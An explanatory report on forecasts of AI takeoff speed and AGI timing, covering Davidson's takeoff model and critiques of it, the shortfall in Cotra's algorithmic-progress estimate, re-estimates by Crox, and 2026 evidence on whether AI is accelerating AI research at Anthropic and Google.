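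Takeoff is shorter in the Monte Carlo runs partly because a low compute requirement for AGI rules out a wide gap, which brings the median gap down to 3.3 OOMs. In many runs, AI research is also easier to automate than other work. The table gives takeoff length in years, assuming AGI arrives by 2100.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, requirements based on Cotra's | 0.8 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 12.5 |
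| Monte Carlo, median requirement of 1e31 FLOP | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own beliefs | 0.3 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

In his own forecast, Davidson adjusted for effects that the model leaves out. He added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting under a year, because AI capabilities might jump suddenly. Otherwise he expected takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulation, because companies need time to gather data, put AI to work and move staff to other tasks.

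He also expected superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks, less than a year after AGI unless people deliberately slowed down. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* quotes a rough calculation of how long the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI would take. If 20,000 researchers double software efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If diminishing returns make a doubling 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, it would take 4 million researcher-years. A developer that trained AGI with 1e32 effective FLOP over four months could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the same computers. The copies would finish the work in about two weeks, rounded up to a month in the calculation. This assumes that they can work in parallel without waiting for experiments or long training runs, and Davidson acknowledges that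 they might have to wait.

### When AGI arrives

The Monte Carlo median for full automation is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 Davidson gives for Cotra's framework. The compute requirements are nearly the same in both, although he added one order of magnitude because AGI is harder to build than TAI. In a comparison that uses only best guesses, help from AI brings the date forward by about six years, and faster growth in spending brings it forward by about two. Other changes push it back slightly, so the net shift is six years, from 2050 to 2044.

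The online version gives 2040 with its best-guess settings, according to *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*. The difference from 2044 probably comes from a trade-off between training compute and runtime compute, the compute used to run a finished model. A model often does better if it can think for longer or choose among many attempts. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

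By the time anyone could afford a 1e36 FLOP training run, there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion AGIs. Developers could use some of that compute to get the same results from a model trained with 1 to 3 OOMs less compute. Davidson found that including this trade-off brings the best-guess date forward by about five years. The draft model had the trade-off switched off, and the reviewer urged him to turn it on.

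The compute requirement affects the date of full automation more than any of these refinements. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 1e36 to about 1e31 FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to late 2033.

### Why a wider gap brings AGI sooner

If the compute required for AGI stays the same, a wider gap means AI can do 20% of tasks with less compute. Useful AI then arrives earlier and has more time to speed up research, so AGI comes sooner even though takeoff lasts longer. In Davidson's experiments with the model, making takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by three years.

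This result depends partly on a shortcut in the code. A critic who examined the program found that it calculates the requirement for every level of automation from just two numbers, the AGI requirement and the gap. For example, the 5% requirement is always below the 20% requirement by 2.5/7 of the gap, measured in OOMs. The critic considered someone who decides that AGI needs 1,000 times more compute than they had thought, without changing their mind about the first 20% of tasks. The code then gives the following requirements in effective FLOP:

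| Share of tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

Making the hardest tasks harder also lowered the requirements for automating the easiest ones by a factor of about 12, which moved wake-up about 2.5 years earlier. When the critic rewrote the code to keep the early requirements fixed, the wake-up date didn't change and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

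Davidson replied that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20%, they are probably close together below it too. This suggests the gaps above and below 20% are related, but not by a fixed ratio. He also expected the gap between 1% and 20% to be at least about as wide as the gap between 20% and 100%, but the code makes it less than half as wide.

The critic's broader objection was that a result inside the model needs a separate argument to show that it also holds in the world. Whether a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner depends on why it is slower. If the remaining tasks are hard to automate, they may also slow research and make it too expensive to run AI for long periods. The critic represented this by widening the gap to 7 orders of magnitude, lowering ρ in research to −1.25 and removing the runtime trade-off. Takeoff became slower and AGI came later, even though the compute required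 for AGI had not changed. A slower takeoff therefore means earlier AGI only if its causes do not also delay AGI in other ways, and Davidson had not shown this.

New kinds of work that automation might create pose a similar problem. Davidson suggested including them in the AGI requirement and lowering ρ. But the number of new tasks would depend on how long takeoff lasted, so a user would have to guess the length of takeoff before running the model to estimate it.

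Alexander suspected that forecasters adjust their inputs until the date matches what people around them already expect. The FTM has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, so a forecaster has many inputs to adjust. He was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff because there was no popular estimate for it to match.

### What the model leaves out

Davidson lists several omissions from the model, including inputs for training data and for the simulated environments in which AI practises. Takeoff could be slower if developers take a long time to produce these, or faster if they can produce them quickly. Davidson has since written an article arguing, according to its title, that data bottlenecks will slow an intelligence explosion but won't prevent it. Forethought's page on him lists the article under September 2026.

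The model also assumes that AI is used as soon as it is capable enough. Delays would postpone early AI's help with research. Davidson expects them to be short in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation and fewer wary customers. He partly allows for delays by using a narrower gap, but the reviewer doubted that this was an adequate substitute. Growth can accelerate without limit only if the time between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero.

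Finally, spending in the model rises at preset rates after wake-up, and companies never assess whether an investment will be profitable. Davidson has called this a significant weakness, because AI companies might fail to capture enough of the value they create to pay for ever-larger training runs.

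## How the inputs compared with events, and what later models changed

In 2023 Hadshar ran the interactive version of the Direct Approach on forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts spent four months predicting catastrophic risks and the trends behind them. About a third of the experts who answered the relevant questions specialised in neither AI nor existential risk. The table shows the forecasts as yearly multiples, alongside the rates that researchers have since measured.

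| | Epoch's 2023 defaults | Superforecasters | Experts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training spending | 1.34 to 1.91 | 1.06 to 1.11 | 1.06 to 1.20 | 3.5 |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6 to 4.5 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.7 | about 3 |
| Model's median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 | – |
| Model's probability of TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% | – |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% | – |

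Slow growth in spending delayed the dates most, closely followed by slow algorithmic progress. The tournament closed in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some forecasters argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for years, that technology companies were tightening their budgets, and that developers were running short of text.

Spending then grew far faster than anyone's range allowed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. At that rate spending doubles every six and a half months, compared with every six and a half years at the superforecasters' fastest rate. Even the range Epoch adopted in October 2023, 2.46-fold to 3.46-fold a year, tops out slightly below the measured rate.

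Epoch did better on algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how quickly algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance. Epoch estimated that this compute halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Another research team estimated threefold a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold. All three are well above the tournament's ranges.

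MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches a much higher figure by tracking the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given benchmark score. One reader thought 60 too high but 3 too low for measuring catch-up, since the lower estimate leaves out distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) and other work after the main training run. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so the catch-up rate probably overstates how fast algorithms help the leading developers, which makes threefold the safer input for these forecasts.

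The forecasters' own probabilities of TAI are harder to judge. They were far lower than the model's, even when the model used the forecasters' inputs, so most of the disagreement with Epoch must have been about the rest of the model, such as whether enough compute would bring a year of 15% economic growth. The forecasters badly underestimated the inputs, but no year of such growth has occurred yet, so it is too early to tell whether they were right to doubt the rest of the model.

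### Crox's re-estimate of Davidson's model

In 2025, John Crox made two changes to the online version of Davidson's takeoff model, the first of which was to replace its growth rates. Epoch's data showed physical training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms becoming three times as efficient, so effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold under the original settings. Crox kept Davidson's exponent of 1.25 for returns to software research and let research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, which produces threefold algorithmic progress because 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

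The second change lowered the compute requirement for AGI from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. Crox worked upwards from existing models, assuming that the best systems of late 2024, at about 1e27 effective FLOP, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's settings put about six orders of magnitude between automating 1% and 100% of tasks, and Crox placed full automation 5.3 orders of magnitude above the 2024 systems.

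The two changes give these dates for full automation:

| | Requirement of 1e36 FLOP | Requirement of 2e32 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of about 2.5-fold a year | 2040 | 2032 |
| Growth of about 12-fold a year | late 2034 | late 2028 |

The lower requirement alone moves the date eight years earlier, and faster growth alone moves it five or six years earlier. Together they move it by less than the sum, because each order of magnitude takes less time to cross when growth is faster.

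The change with the larger effect has the weaker evidence. Crox admitted that the 2.5% figure was hard to ground in data and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. He pointed to tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which late-2024 systems matched human researchers given about four hours for a machine-learning task. He also reasoned that AI that did 1% of a researcher's work should be worth about $500 a month to someone paid $500,000 a year, which seemed believable to him. Neither argument measures the share of tasks that AI can do.

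The gap above the anchor is just as uncertain. Davidson expected the gap between 1% and 20% of tasks to be at least about as wide as the four orders of magnitude between 20% and 100%, which is twice what Crox used. If that is right and difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of the share, the requirement becomes about 6e33 FLOP, which delays the date by only 1.4 years at 12-fold growth. A more basic problem is that AI research is probably easier to automate than most work, so an anchor taken from it may be too low for the whole economy.

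Crox's headline date of 2030 is the mean of three scenarios, which reach full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. He calculated these dates in a spreadsheet that slows the growth of compute as costs rise and leaves out AI's help with research until the last year or so. The mean therefore does not come from Davidson's feedback loop.

He expected the revenue of leading AI companies to grow three- to tenfold in 2025, and that year's models to use about ten times GPT-4's training compute, which he put at 3e25 FLOP. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue grew 4.7-fold, excluding Google's Gemini. Grok 4, still the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, used about 17 times GPT-4's compute. In the forecast's central scenario, AI could automate 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and 20% by the end of 2026, but would barely change the pace of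 progress before 2028. The expectation of little change in pace now looks wrong for at least one company.

### Why Cotra's algorithm forecast was too slow

In a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes most of Cotra's error to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which ran at about threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold she and Davidson expected. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

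Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They rebuilt six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much training compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, on the ImageNet benchmark. The newest needed 44 times less than AlexNet had. The compute required had therefore halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

Cotra then slowed this to a halving every two to three and a half years, reasoning that researchers can tune their methods directly to a narrow benchmark but not to a transformative task that no one has achieved. Later research suggested that progress is faster on harder tasks, where the measured rate can be an order of magnitude higher than on easy ones. By 2019 matching AlexNet was easy, so few large savings remained there, and much more could be gained at the frontier. In orders of magnitude per year,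 about two thirds of Cotra's shortfall came from the ImageNet rate and one third from her adjustment.

The tournament forecasters had to predict progress on the same AlexNet measure. Some noticed that its public leaderboard had received no new entries and concluded that efficiency might stop improving. That conclusion was reasonable for the question they were asked, but it was a poor input for a forecast about language models.

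Alexander reports that total effective compute grew 10.7-fold, against an expected 3.6-fold. Crox's article puts the growth at about 12-fold, against an expected 2.5-fold. Both use threefold algorithmic progress, so their totals differ because of physical compute, which grew 3.6-fold in Alexander's table (the same number as his expected total) and four- to fivefold in Crox's text. The expected figures also differ mainly in physical compute. Crox's 2.5 comes from the settings of Davidson's online model, while Alexander's expected 3.6 covers Cotra and Davidson together.

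Measured in orders of magnitude per year, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall by Alexander's figures, but only a little over half by Crox's. The error in Cotra's spending forecast may also grow, because she had spending doubling only every two years after 2025. Her chip forecast was closer. She had prices halving every 2.5 years, which means 1.32 times as much compute per dollar each year, and Epoch measures 1.49.

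David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter, raised a different problem, which Alexander repeated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, plus or minus one, though her final formula used a single order of magnitude. She compared, among other things, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of her comparisons had nothing to do with 2020 algorithms and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. This undermines the use of 2020 as the base year, because no one knows how many years of algorithmic progress to subtract from a requirement that isn't specific to 2020 algorithms.

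### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Better growth rates bring the dates forward even without feedback from AI. Evidence on Davidson's feedback loop appeared in late 2026, but the two main sources conflict.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. They examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

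METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

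Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of it. The public evidence is weaker than METR's confidence might suggest. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, released models alone also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, though the scores of unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain.

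Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures of AI capabilities sped up in 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, but warns that the speedup may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR's baseline period already includes more than a year of this faster progress, so the doubling is in addition to the 2024 speedup.

These figures can be roughly compared with Davidson's model by assuming that the index tracks orders of magnitude of effective compute, and that in a normal year physical compute adds 0.7 and algorithms add 0.5. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has made algorithmic progress about 2.7 times as fast. Using the 1.4 estimate for overall progress instead, the algorithmic speedup is 1.8. Davidson guessed a speedup of 1.3 to 1.8 for AI that could automate 20% of the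 economy's tasks, so on these assumptions Anthropic's speedup is at the top of that range or well above it.

The simplified production function in Davidson's model can also be used to estimate automation from a given speed-up. A speed-up of 1.8 implies that AI has automated between 18% and 44% of research tasks, depending on how much AI labour is available, and a speed-up of 2.7 implies 28% to 63%. Crox's figure of 20% for the end of 2026 falls within the range for 1.8, but his expectation that this much automation would hardly affect the pace is inconsistent with both speed-ups.

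Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some components of the company's AI research but has not significantly accelerated it end to end. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed the new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

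The two companies may simply differ. A difference in method is not an obvious explanation, because both compared recent capability scores with an earlier trend, though each used its own index. OpenAI's public code suggests some effect on programming. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex tool merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. This is weak evidence about research as a whole, since faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was the bottleneck.

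Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she judges that Anthropic has probably crossed a threshold in its safety policy, which is AI-driven progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. She writes that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds implies superintelligence within a year. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

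### What later models changed

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, replaces Davidson's preset spending rates with investors who weigh what they could consume now against what more compute would produce later. Its developers included Ho, Barnett and Besiroglu. Investors in the model don't wait for a "wake-up", so expected automation can raise spending before the automation happens. This removes one arbitrary input but makes the result depend on how well investors foresee the future. Revenue has supported the spending so far, growing 4.7-fold in 2025, faster than training costs. Ege Erdil, another of GATE's developers, still expects full automation late. His median is 2040, and he gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 produces AI more competent than any human expert, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

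Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) isolated the software loop, in which AI improves algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. New chips and buildings take years, but better algorithms can run on existing computers. The loop speeds up or fades depending on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, so if r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With Davidson's 2023 estimate of 1.25, each takes about 13% less time.

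That margin is thin. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that models of an intelligence explosion lack a parameter for how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and recombine it. With r at 1.25, the loop fades if doubling the number of AI researchers yields less than about 74% more useful research. Davidson assumed no such loss when he estimated a two-week doubling by 100 million copies. In a November 2025 article, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch called for experiments to settle the debate, because the existing data were less reliable than most people realised.

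The AI Futures Model (December 2025) replaces the compute threshold with a time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long a person would need. This differs from Cotra's horizon length, which concerns feedback during training. In METR's original measurements, the time horizon doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team guessed serious self-improvement would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, and that the best models were close to one day in February 2026. Going from a working day to a working month takes 4.4 doublings, which would end in about May 2027 at the faster rate and September 2028 at the slower. The main weakness is that the horizon on METR's tests does not translate directly into useful work on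 real projects.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the new timelines that the AI Futures Project issued after METR's report on Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expects superintelligence in 2027. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20%, so they disagree less than their median dates suggest.

In May 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek derived a condition for explosive growth when several kinds of research reinforce one another. Davidson's older figures illustrate it. Let s be the percentage by which research speeds up when AI labour grows by 1%. With software alone, growth explodes if s × 1.25 > 1, so s must exceed 0.8. For hardware research, the figure corresponding to 1.25 is about 5. If AI contributes equally to both, the condition becomes s × (1.25 + 5) > 1, and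 s need only exceed 0.16.

The lower threshold is easier to reach but harder to sustain. In Davidson's takeoff model, extra AI labour becomes less useful as the tasks left to people become bottlenecks, so s falls towards zero unless AI keeps taking over new tasks. A loop that depends on new hardware would also be much slower than one that runs on software alone, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch's latest figure.
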